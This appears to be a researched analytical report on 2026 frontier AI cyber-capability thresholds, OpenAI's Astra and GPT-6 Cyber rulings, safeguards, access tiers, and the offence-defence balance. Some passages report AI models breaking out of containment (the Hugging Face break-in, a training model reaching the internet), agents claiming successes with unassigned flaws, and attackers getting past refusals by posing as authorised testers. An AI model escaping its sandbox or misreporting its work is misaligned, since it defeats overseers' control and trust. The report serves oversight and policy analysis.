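The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers could give each one a probability. If the argument depends on five independent claims that are each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all five are true is only 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If any of them is false, the developer no longer has a sound argument that the model is safe, although the model may still be safe.

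### Why tests lead to "cannot rule out"

To argue that a model lacks a dangerous cyber capability, a developer needs a test that the model fails. If the model passes every test, the developer can no longer make this argument. But the results don't show that the model could carry out a severe attack, because the tests are usually easier than real attacks. The developer can then say only that it "cannot rule out" the capability.

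When a model passes an easy test, an evaluator learns almost nothing about whether it has a dangerous ability. As a made-up example, suppose the evaluator thinks there is a 30% chance that the model has the ability, and assumes that any model with the ability would pass. If 40% of models without the ability would also pass, a pass raises the evaluator's estimate to 52%. If the test is so easy that 90% of them would pass, the estimate rises only to 32%. A fail would lower the estimate to zero in both cases, so even an easy test can rule out the ability in a weak model.

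OpenAI has retired two of the tests it used for the High level, a set of capture-the-flag tasks and the CVE-Bench benchmark, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. Astra scored perfectly on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, though memory may have helped. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, but recalled a different published flaw and used it to get in.

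When a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can build harder tests. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on software like that in the company's internal systems. All but one of the flaws are zero-days, which a model can't have read about. A developer can also have the model attack real software. A working exploit for an up-to-date browser is direct evidence of the ability named in OpenAI's Critical level, so nobody has to argue that the test resembles a real attack. Evaluators have no equivalent test for cyber enablement, because they can't let amateurs attack a real power grid.

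### OpenAI's rulings in 2026

| Date | Ruling | Evidence OpenAI published | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High, as a precaution | Results on tests it later retired | The released model, with its safeguards on |
| 7 August | Critical not ruled out for Astra | A statement about internal tests and expert opinion, with no scores | Nothing |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Benchmark scores and attacks on an unnamed browser and operating system | Irregular's separate results, published two days later |
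| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber is Critical | Benchmark scores and new flaws in Firefox and Linux | Mozilla's assessment of the Firefox flaws, and the fixes |

In late 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though each new model could reach High. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first model it treated this way. In March 2026, it extended the same safeguards to a general-purpose model for the first time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). By September, even GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in its family, had the High label.

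Treating a model as High is sensible when tests can't determine whether it meets the definition. But it makes the label less informative, because outsiders can't tell whether a model met the definition or only came close enough to warrant caution.

OpenAI moved even faster with Astra. On 7 August, it announced a conclusion it had reached the night before, based on expert assessments and tests from the previous few days. It quoted both conditions for Critical (zero-day exploits against many hardened systems and new strategies for whole attacks) but didn't say which one it was worried about. Astra was unreleased, so outsiders couldn't verify the announcement, but the warning was still useful because it came early. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI also told the US government it planned to delay the release.

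Twenty-five days later, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical. Meeting either condition is enough for that classification, and OpenAI again didn't say outright which one Astra had met. But its description closely follows the zero-day condition, as does the explanation that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, gave reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*.

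The strongest evidence came from the attacks that OpenAI's experts supervised. OpenAI gave Astra a goal, the software's source code and some standard research tools, and let it run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. After 29 hours, Astra had broken out of a browser and could run commands on the computer. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also found several previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to take full control of it, all within 12 hours.

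The experts were there to keep the work safe and check the results. OpenAI did not allow them to give Astra ideas or influence the direction of its research, so they presumably did not steer it towards promising parts of the software. They did have to point out that the first browser was too easy a target, but this was a small contribution compared with finding the flaws.

These results less clearly satisfy the rest of the definition. OpenAI requires exploits for "many" hardened critical systems, but its experts tested a browser and an operating system. Irregular's tests also produced successful attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, but none on "fully hardened" targets. A stricter judge could have left Astra at "cannot rule out".

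OpenAI's decision still seems reasonable. Testing every critical system would be impractical, and Astra had already done the hard part on two well-defended ones without guidance. But the evidence for the second Critical condition is much weaker. Astra solved nine of Irregular's ten long attack scenarios at least once, but these were simulations, and OpenAI reported no new strategy for a whole attack on a real hardened target.

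Outsiders couldn't repeat the most important tests. OpenAI withheld the product names and exploit details because the flaws might still be unpatched. That is a good reason for secrecy, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's and Irregular's accounts.

Outside evaluators provide evidence for these decisions but don't make them, and they depend on the developer for access and time. AISI's contribution to the Astra card covered how easily people can monitor the model, but AISI did not finish its tests of Astra working as an agent. It also found that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyberattacks, which makes it harder for an evaluator to notice that the model has recognised a test.

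GPT-6 Cyber's rating in November was less surprising, because OpenAI trained it from Astra, which was already Critical, and says it does better than Astra on most security tasks. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, a Russian-language report, attributes the rating to the zero-day condition. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, links to a separate system card, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber's High rating in August with the system card to follow.

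The November evidence is also easier to check. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Help Net Security quotes Brian Grinstead, a Firefox engineer, as saying that Firefox was already one of the world's "most hardened and scrutinized codebases" at the start of the year, and that several generations of AI models had since helped to harden it further. CNA reports that the model helped develop exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, and that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers.

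This supports the claim that the model can find serious flaws in hardened software. It is weaker evidence that the model can do so "without human intervention", because OpenAI's researchers were using it and the reported totals don't show how much they guided it.

### Google and Anthropic

Google distinguishes between crossing an alert threshold and reaching a capability level. In 2025, a Gemini model crossed the alert threshold for cyber uplift, but Google judged that it had not reached the level itself, according to the Future of Life Institute. When OpenAI was similarly unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex, it treated the model as High. Because OpenAI gives a model the higher label when in doubt and Google doesn't, the two companies could publish opposite-sounding findings from equally worrying results.

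Google's decisions are also hard to compare with each other because, between that alert and its assessment of Gemini 3 Pro, Google replaced a level based on cost with one based on harm. A model that came close to the old level might be further from the current one, or past it, even if its abilities were the same.

Anthropic had no formal cyber threshold to apply to Mythos Preview, but it restricted access to the model. In June 2026 it released a safer version of Mythos. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release.

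This approach let Anthropic act without first proving that the model met a definition, and so avoid arguments over words like "hardened" and "many". But outsiders have no stated standard to hold the company to. They can't tell what test results would have led it to release Mythos Preview normally, or would have stopped the June release.

### Do similar models get the same label?

OpenAI's labels for its own models are fairly consistent with the models' scores. The table orders six models by their ExploitGym results. The figures are OpenAI's, and a dash marks a test with no comparable result.

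| Model | Label | ExploitGym | SEC-bench Pro (finding flaws in browser engines) | Sandbox Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | High | 11.6% | 34.2% | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | High | 22.1% | 66.3% | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 30.3% | 79.1% | 1 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | 32.1% | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | 42.4% | 85.4% | 10 of 22 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | 48.5% | – | – |

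No model rated High scores above one rated Critical, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Astra, rated Critical, is only 6 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, rated High, on SEC-bench Pro, but it solved ten times as many challenges on Sandbox Bench. OpenAI would have struggled to justify different labels for the two models using SEC-bench Pro alone.

The High label also covers a wide range of scores. GPT-5.6-Cyber and Luna are both labeled High, although GPT-5.6-Cyber scores about 20 points higher on ExploitGym. Astra has a different label but scores only about 10 points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considered the evidence sufficient to place GPT-6 Sol and Luna below Critical. For Sol, it could cite a 5.5% success rate on OpenAI's set of recent V8 flaws, compared with 31.5% for Astra.

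GPT-5.6-Cyber is the most difficult case. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes it as a version of GPT-5.6 Sol trained for tasks such as finding zero-days and developing exploit chains. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026), OpenAI's researchers used it to find two unknown flaws in V8 and serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and the core of an operating system. These findings look much like the evidence against Astra, but OpenAI kept GPT-5.6-Cyber at High.

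One likely reason is that people were using GPT-5.6-Cyber to do research, while Astra worked largely alone, and the definition of Critical requires exploits without human intervention. The other is that the browser attack seems to have gone less far than Astra's, which got out of the browser altogether. Help Net Security says the V8 flaws could be combined to escape the browser's sandbox, but OpenAI refers to the "heap sandbox", which is a barrier inside V8.

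The definition explains some of the difference between OpenAI's labels, and OpenAI uses judgement for cases near the line. Different companies can also make quite different decisions after similar test results. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished AISI's simulated company network in 7 of 10 attempts, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. OpenAI rated Sol as High and launched it as its flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) argues that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk. Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview restricted. Both companies had a model that could take over a weakly defended network, and they disagreed mainly about how widely they could safely release it.

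## What does crossing a threshold oblige a developer to do?

A developer whose model crosses a cyber threshold has to add safeguards, and the level determines how soon. Under its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI needs them in place before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it needs them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Much of this duty is self-imposed. When OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with the law, it said the *Preparedness Framework* includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

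### Three kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | Examples | Route to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring, account bans | Someone with an ordinary account asks for help with an attack |
| Limits on access | Identity checks, tiers for vetted defenders | An attacker obtains a version that refuses less |
| Protection of weights | Encryption, restricted staff access, outside audits | A thief copies the model and runs it without the other safeguards |

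Developers limit use in layers. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers or read the model's internal activity, can block what the model would have allowed. Developers also monitor use over time for suspicious patterns, so that staff can ban an account.

A developer that relies on monitoring expects some harmful help to get through and tries to stop the user before the damage becomes unacceptable. The developer has many chances to catch the gang that extorts dental practices, because the gang needs the model for every victim, but fewer chances to catch someone who needs only one working exploit.

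Refusal training also leaves the dangerous ability in place. The Frontier Model Forum notes that further training can undo the refusals, and that methods for removing the ability itself are still largely experimental. Developers therefore need to protect the weights, since anyone who stole them could train the refusals away.

For each known route to severe harm, OpenAI has to show that users can't get the model's help, that monitors would stop them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. It doesn't need every safeguard for every user, so it can offer a model that rarely refuses as long as it is confident about who is using the model.

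OpenAI relies on other safeguards against break-ins during its own tests, like the one at Hugging Face. It isolates the model, monitors its actions and trains it to stay within its instructions.

### Why cyber requests are hard to filter

Suppose an electricity company hires a security tester, who asks a model to find a flaw in the company's software and write an exploit for it. The tester needs a working exploit to show that an attacker could use the flaw, because otherwise it may not be worth an emergency repair. Someone with a grudge against the company could send the same request.

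A filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart. The Frontier Model Forum says that effective screening often has to consider who is asking, what the target is and whether the help would get an attacker past a bottleneck, but a developer may know little about any of these.

Even an accurate classifier would block many legitimate requests if most requests are legitimate. Suppose, for example, that criminals send 100 of every 100,000 requests for exploits. A classifier that catches 90% of the criminal requests and wrongly blocks 5% of the others would stop 90 criminal requests and 4,995 legitimate ones. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models.

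When developers limit access, they check the person instead of the request. But credentials can be forged, people change jobs, and some criminals work for legitimate organisations. The Frontier Model Forum points out that strict checks also tend to exclude small organisations that have no staff to deal with them.

### Tiers for defenders

OpenAI calls its access programme Daybreak. It checks applicants' identities, makes them attest that their work is authorised, and monitors what they do. Since September 2026 it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

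The table shows the tiers as OpenAI described them in August. The last column gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing exploit chains, that the model completed in OpenAI's own test. The first two figures are for GPT-5.6 Sol and the third is for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

| Tier | Intended work | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| General access | Ordinary use | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malware, responding to break-ins | 2.0% |
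| Daybreak Red | Developing exploits and testing the security of live systems, with authorisation | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers that screen requests, but this made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests, because the model itself still refused them. Red offers models that OpenAI has trained to refuse much less, and the safety argument for them depends mainly on vetting and monitoring customers.

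OpenAI released Astra to the public with its advanced cyber abilities restricted and planned to give those abilities first to a small group of testers and then to Daybreak Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, went to selected Daybreak Red customers in November, and NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* (2026) reports that all approved Red customers were to get it over the following weeks. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, OpenAI added stricter account security and more frequent checks when a request involves high-risk activity.

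Anthropic was more restrictive with Mythos Preview. It withheld the whole model from the public and uses it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Launches Daybreak Cybersecurity Platform as a Rival to Mythos*. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to rely on refusals and classifiers to prevent misuse by millions of users. But people who want the model for purposes unrelated to security can't use it either, whereas OpenAI's approach gives them immediate access to Astra.

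### Did OpenAI halt development of Astra?

For Critical models, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". The table shows what OpenAI did in 2026. Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Date | What OpenAI paused | What continued or restarted |
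|---|---|---|
| July, after the Hugging Face break-in | Research runs in which its leading models could execute code or reach the internet; for two weeks, some RL training, including some of Astra's | A more limited way of executing code |
| 7 August: Critical "cannot be ruled out" | Astra work that didn't meet new security controls | Astra work that did |
| 18 August | Its largest planned RL run, and many Astra tasks | Smaller training runs; some Astra training and tests |
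| 28 August | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run |
| 1 September: Astra rated Critical | Nothing new | Preparations for release, which followed within days |

On the day of its first warning, OpenAI listed the new controls, including isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI added that a single breach should no longer be enough to let a model reach the internet. It also said that if the monitors report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

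On 1 September, OpenAI said that Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model to develop exploits for unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. The safeguards also had to detect and contain harmful actions by the model itself. In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

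The rule arguably worked. OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the level, and it gave up weeks of work on its most valuable models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. The rule is presumably meant to prevent unprotected work on a dangerous model, and pausing only the unprotected work does that. The public also got a more restricted model than it otherwise would have.

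OpenAI arguably did not follow the rule fully, because the rule requires a "halt" and some development of Astra continued throughout. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause in training to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause might have happened even without a threshold. The large run that OpenAI held back until 28 August was for future versions of Astra, not the version it was about to release.

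The wording also gave OpenAI wide latitude. The duty to halt ends once the safeguards are "specified", and specifying safeguards is easier than building them or showing that they work. Astra was not formally Critical until 1 September, and by then OpenAI considered its safeguards sufficient. On the narrowest reading, the duty to halt therefore never applied.

OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It promised a rewrite in August but does not appear to have published one before releasing Astra. The 2025 framework gives a detailed list of security controls for High but not for Critical, so outsiders had no standard for judging what OpenAI did. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* warned in 2025 that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

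OpenAI also judged its own compliance. Its leaders make the decision and can do so without the Safety Advisory Group. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them.

On balance, the rule slowed OpenAI without stopping it. The threshold led to real precautions, but OpenAI decided on them while preparing the release, which writing a framework in advance is meant to avoid.

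On 20 September, about three weeks after the large run restarted, a model in training got past the new network restrictions and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The incident, rather than a capability threshold, prompted this pause, which was closer to a halt than anything OpenAI did in August.

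OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). OpenAI also trains its leading models without live internet access, and it held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

### Do the safeguards hold, and what do they cost?

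The published evidence suggests that safeguards are improving but still let some requests through. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

A determined attacker won't stop after one refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, eight attempts would give about a 51% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and this test measures only the model's refusals, without the classifiers and account bans that would also hinder an attacker. But the calculation shows why a high refusal rate isn't enough without monitoring that detects repeated attempts.

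The GTG-1002 spies and the man who broke into 14 companies both got past refusals by claiming to be testing security with permission, which is also what an honest tester would say. Both used earlier models, so their success is weak evidence of how Astra would respond.

OpenAI had turned off its normal safeguards to measure its models' full ability when the Hugging Face break-in happened. Based on tests it ran afterwards, it believes those safeguards would have prevented the break-in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company also wasn't monitoring the model that escaped, because it had underestimated what the model could do. If a developer bases its monitoring on how dangerous it expects a model to be, it will be least prepared when it underestimates the danger.

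OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing being monitored, though this varies a lot between tasks. OpenAI said the new security requirements also caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

Axios reports that Astra's safeguards may also interrupt users' legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through another company's software stops. OpenAI acknowledges that the limits will block some work by businesses and public agencies to fix weaknesses in their own systems.

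### When a rival is less careful

A developer that pays these costs may lose customers to one that doesn't. OpenAI's framework therefore has a "marginal risk" clause, which concerns how much danger a model adds to what is already available. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it:

- has rigorously confirmed that this has happened
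- judges that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk
- publicly acknowledges the change
- stays more protective than the other developer and shares information to support that claim

The argument for the clause is that strict safeguards interrupt honest users but achieve little if criminals can easily use an equally capable model elsewhere. But the last condition sets a low minimum. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 90% of harmful requests and a rival's stopped 40%, OpenAI could drop to 41% and still be more protective. If every developer had the same clause, all the others could weaken their safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one.

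The condition about overall risk should limit this, but it is hard to apply. Two models rated High can differ greatly in ability, so a rival's weaker model may not offer criminals what OpenAI's would. A second unprotected model also gives criminals an alternative if the first developer bans them.

OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra. But the framework also lets OpenAI consider rivals' models without requiring a public acknowledgement. The Safety Advisory Group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. Google similarly takes other companies' models into account when it judges its own safeguards.

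Shared rules would reduce the pressure behind these clauses. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed common standards requiring every company to prove that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's Greek report *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI said that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it had made such choices without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards.

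The proposal does not specify who would enforce the standards. It would also measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that such scores are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, which matters a great deal in long attacks.

### How long can restrictions last?

Open-weight models are a harder problem because their developers can't withdraw them once released. Anyone can download one, train away its refusals and run it where no one is monitoring. Account bans and weight security don't help, because users don't need an account and the weights are already public.

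In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks. If the same lag applied to Astra, open-weight models would match it between about January and April 2027. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two models, and the lag may be longer for the hardest work, such as attacking hardened software. But the lag was shorter than in 2025.

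Restricting a closed model therefore delays the spread of its abilities but does not prevent it. OpenAI accepts this in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, which describes a "defender's window", a brief period when defenders can find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become widely available to attackers.

If vetting delays a defender's access by two months and the window lasts four to seven months, 29% to 50% of the window will have passed before the defender can start work. The Vanguard USA reports that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue already put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

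That complaint is strongest for work that open-weight models can already do, because restricting a closed model then protects few victims. It is weaker for abilities that only the newest closed models have. Many of the attackers caught so far used commercial models such as Claude, even though open-weight ones were available. Known cases are a skewed sample, but they suggest that some criminals still prefer commercial models, where the developer can cut off their access.

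## Will AI help defenders as much as attackers?

Google and OpenAI both based their cyber policies partly on how they expect AI to affect defence. Google chose moderate security for its model weights partly because it expected automated defences to limit the damage from theft, while OpenAI worries that automation could upset the current balance between attackers and defenders. Even a model that does very well on hacking tests may add little harm if AI strengthens defence enough. Otherwise, Google may be protecting its weights too lightly.

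Researchers discuss this question in terms of the offence-defence balance. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) defines it as how much one side must invest to win compared with the other. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists other meanings, such as how much damage attacks do, and argues that pushing the balance towards defence is more useful than working out which side it favours. That is good advice for governments, but a developer deciding how tightly to guard its model weights still needs an estimate of who has the advantage.

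### Reasons to expect defenders to gain

A software maker can scan its own code for flaws before release, when attackers can't yet use them. After release, one fix protects everybody who installs it, so an attacker who had found the same flaw loses all those targets. If programmers remove flaws faster than they add them, attackers should find fewer over time.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) summarises the legal scholar Swire's argument that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers, because software flaws are hard to keep secret anyway and programmers who learn of one can change the code. By contrast, an army gains much less from publishing the location of its land mines.

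AI may also prevent security flaws. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI president Brockman says the company is starting to train models to write extremely secure code. He also expects models to prove mathematically that programs are secure, which has been too much work for people for most software. He gives no results for either.

Defenders can protect against undiscovered flaws by reducing the amount of code that strangers can reach. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for such code in 25 projects. After Anthropic reported its findings to the makers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for remote access, they put about 20% of its code out of reach of anyone who hasn't logged in.

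### Reasons to expect attackers to gain

Defenders have to close every way into a system, because an attacker needs only one. Many of these openings are old. "Copy Fail", a flaw that let ordinary users take full control of many Linux systems, was discovered in 2026 after researchers had a language model examine the code for "about an hour", according to The Stack's *Linux bug “Copy Fail”*. Voss traces it to three changes made in 2011, 2015 and 2017, each harmless on its own. Maintainers patched it in eight days, but for about nine years an attacker with a good enough tool could have found it first.

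Fixes also arrive late, because somebody has to confirm a flaw, report it, write a patch and release it, and every user then has to install it. A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. The exploit_agent system that Google discovered used patches this way to break into web software. Some old equipment never gets a patch, because its maker has stopped supporting it or its owner can't shut down a plant to install one.

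### When does more searching help?

AI lets both attackers and defenders search much harder for flaws. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when both sides invest more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises their result for cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when total investment is low and defenders when it is high.

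A simplified model shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search separately, and each has the same chance, *p*, of finding any particular flaw. The attacker can use the flaws that he finds and the defender hasn't fixed. If the defender fixes a share *f* of what it finds in time, then on average

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *f* × *p*)

| Chance of finding each flaw (*p*) | Usable flaws if the defender fixes everything it finds | Usable flaws if it fixes a tenth in time |
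|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 25.0 | 47.5 |
| 95% | 4.8 | 86.0 |
| 99% | 1.0 | 89.2 |

In the middle column, better searching helps the attacker at first and the defender later. But even when both sides find 99% of the flaws, the attacker has about a 63% chance of having at least one that works. In the last column, better searching helps the attacker throughout, because the defender leaves most flaws open even after finding nearly all of them.

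Both sides probably find the easy flaws first, so a defender's fixes would remove more of what an attacker finds than the model assumes. But programmers keep adding code with new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe's result doesn't hold for every technology. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), they found that the effect of investment varied widely and that some weapons, such as missiles, probably favour attack.

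### What defenders have found so far

Firefox is a good test of whether the supply of flaws is running down, because people searched it with three increasingly capable models in 2026. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla then found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Claude Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). In November, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had helped find another 81 high-severity flaws in Firefox.

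Those 81 are roughly a year's worth at the 2025 rate, in a browser that AI had just searched twice. Some may be in new code, but there is no sign yet that AI is running out of flaws to find. Mozilla has kept up well with fixes, though. By early November it had fixed more than 60 of GPT-6 Cyber's findings, according to the German technology site Hardwareluxx.

Anthropic's defensive programme, Project Glasswing, has produced much larger numbers. In a survey, its partners reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Anthropic considers this an undercount. CNA doesn't say how many the partners fixed.

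Figures for fixes exist for the open-source projects that Anthropic scans itself. The May figures for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), the September figures from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), and the November figures from *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

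| 2026 | Flaws the AI reported finding | Sent to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 202 or 421 |
| Early November | 37,966 | 4,866 | 217 |

September has two totals because Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 fixes and its dashboard listed 421. The November figure is from the ledger, so it may also be too low. By the November count, maintainers had fixed 0.6% of everything the AI found but 4.5% of what Anthropic had sent them. The second percentage is the fairer measure of maintainers' performance because they can't fix what they haven't been told about.

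Anthropic gave three explanations in May for the small number of fixes. It had reported most of the flaws recently, and the usual deadline for a fix is 90 days. It was probably missing some fixes that maintainers had made quietly. And maintainers, many of them volunteers, were overloaded. The first explanation is now much weaker, because the flaws reported by May passed that deadline in August.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Checking a report takes time even when the report is wrong. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Across all projects, the ledger listed 1,654 duplicates by then, nearly eight times the number of fixes.

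### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Garrity, whose employer VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities, thinks AI is valuable for finding flaws but doubts that these flaws matter as much as Anthropic implied. Among those that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about 0.5% of the year's total, to Anthropic, and knew of attackers using only two of them.

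Finding these flaws faster won't lead to many more attacks if attackers keep ignoring nearly all of them. But if attackers are as work-averse as Allodi and Massacci argued, they will ignore fewer flaws as AI makes exploits easier to write. There may also be only two known cases because defenders fixed the flaws in time, and the count may miss attackers who quietly use a zero-day. Garrity's figures are strong evidence that counts of findings exaggerate what defenders have achieved, but weaker evidence that the flaws are harmless.

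Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, is also suspicious of the results. He complains that Anthropic withholds the details, and he denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If other models are just as good, attackers don't need Mythos, so keeping it from them gives defenders less of a head start.

### One batch, from discovery to installed fix

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI ran a system of AI agents on the latest version of the Linux kernel. The table shows the results, with figures from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) and CNA.

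| Time | Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | Agents list possible flaws | 2,308 |
| 30 hours of checking | Agents reproduce them on test machines | 1,724 |
| By day 10 | Agents have exploits that give an ordinary user full control | 948 |
| Day 10 | Maintainers have fixed the flaw in the main version of Linux | 61 |
| Day 10 | A patch is waiting for inclusion | 43 |
| By 5 November | OpenAI has sent critical findings to maintainers, with proposed patches | 304 |
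| Not published | Users have installed the fix | Unknown |

The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. OpenAI's researchers review every exploit and patch before sending it on. This review is warranted because, in an early run, 20 of the 200 successes the agents reported had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* notes that maintainers had already patched 61 of the flaws by the time OpenAI finished its analysis, so those fixes are weak evidence of how quickly maintainers responded to OpenAI. Another 299 were under public discussion. Subtracting both groups from 948 leaves 588, the number OpenAI calls previously unknown, so other people had apparently found 38% of the 948 flaws independently.

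This overlap helps defenders in the long run, because if different searchers tend to find the same flaws, each fix is likely to remove one that an attacker would have found. In the short run, however, attackers with a similar system could already know about hundreds of these flaws.

Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote on 8 November that "fixes are now coming in faster than the new reports", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*. He added that this sounded lovely "if true".

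Even then, the companies that package Linux have to pass on each fix, and owners have to install it and often restart their machines. A factory controller that runs Linux may wait years for a fix. Fixes reach browser users much faster, because one company writes them and the browser updates itself. According to The Hacker News (2026), in mid-July Google patched a serious Chrome flaw that an earlier OpenAI model had found. OpenAI announced it on 10 August, so most users had several weeks to get the update before the flaw was publicized.

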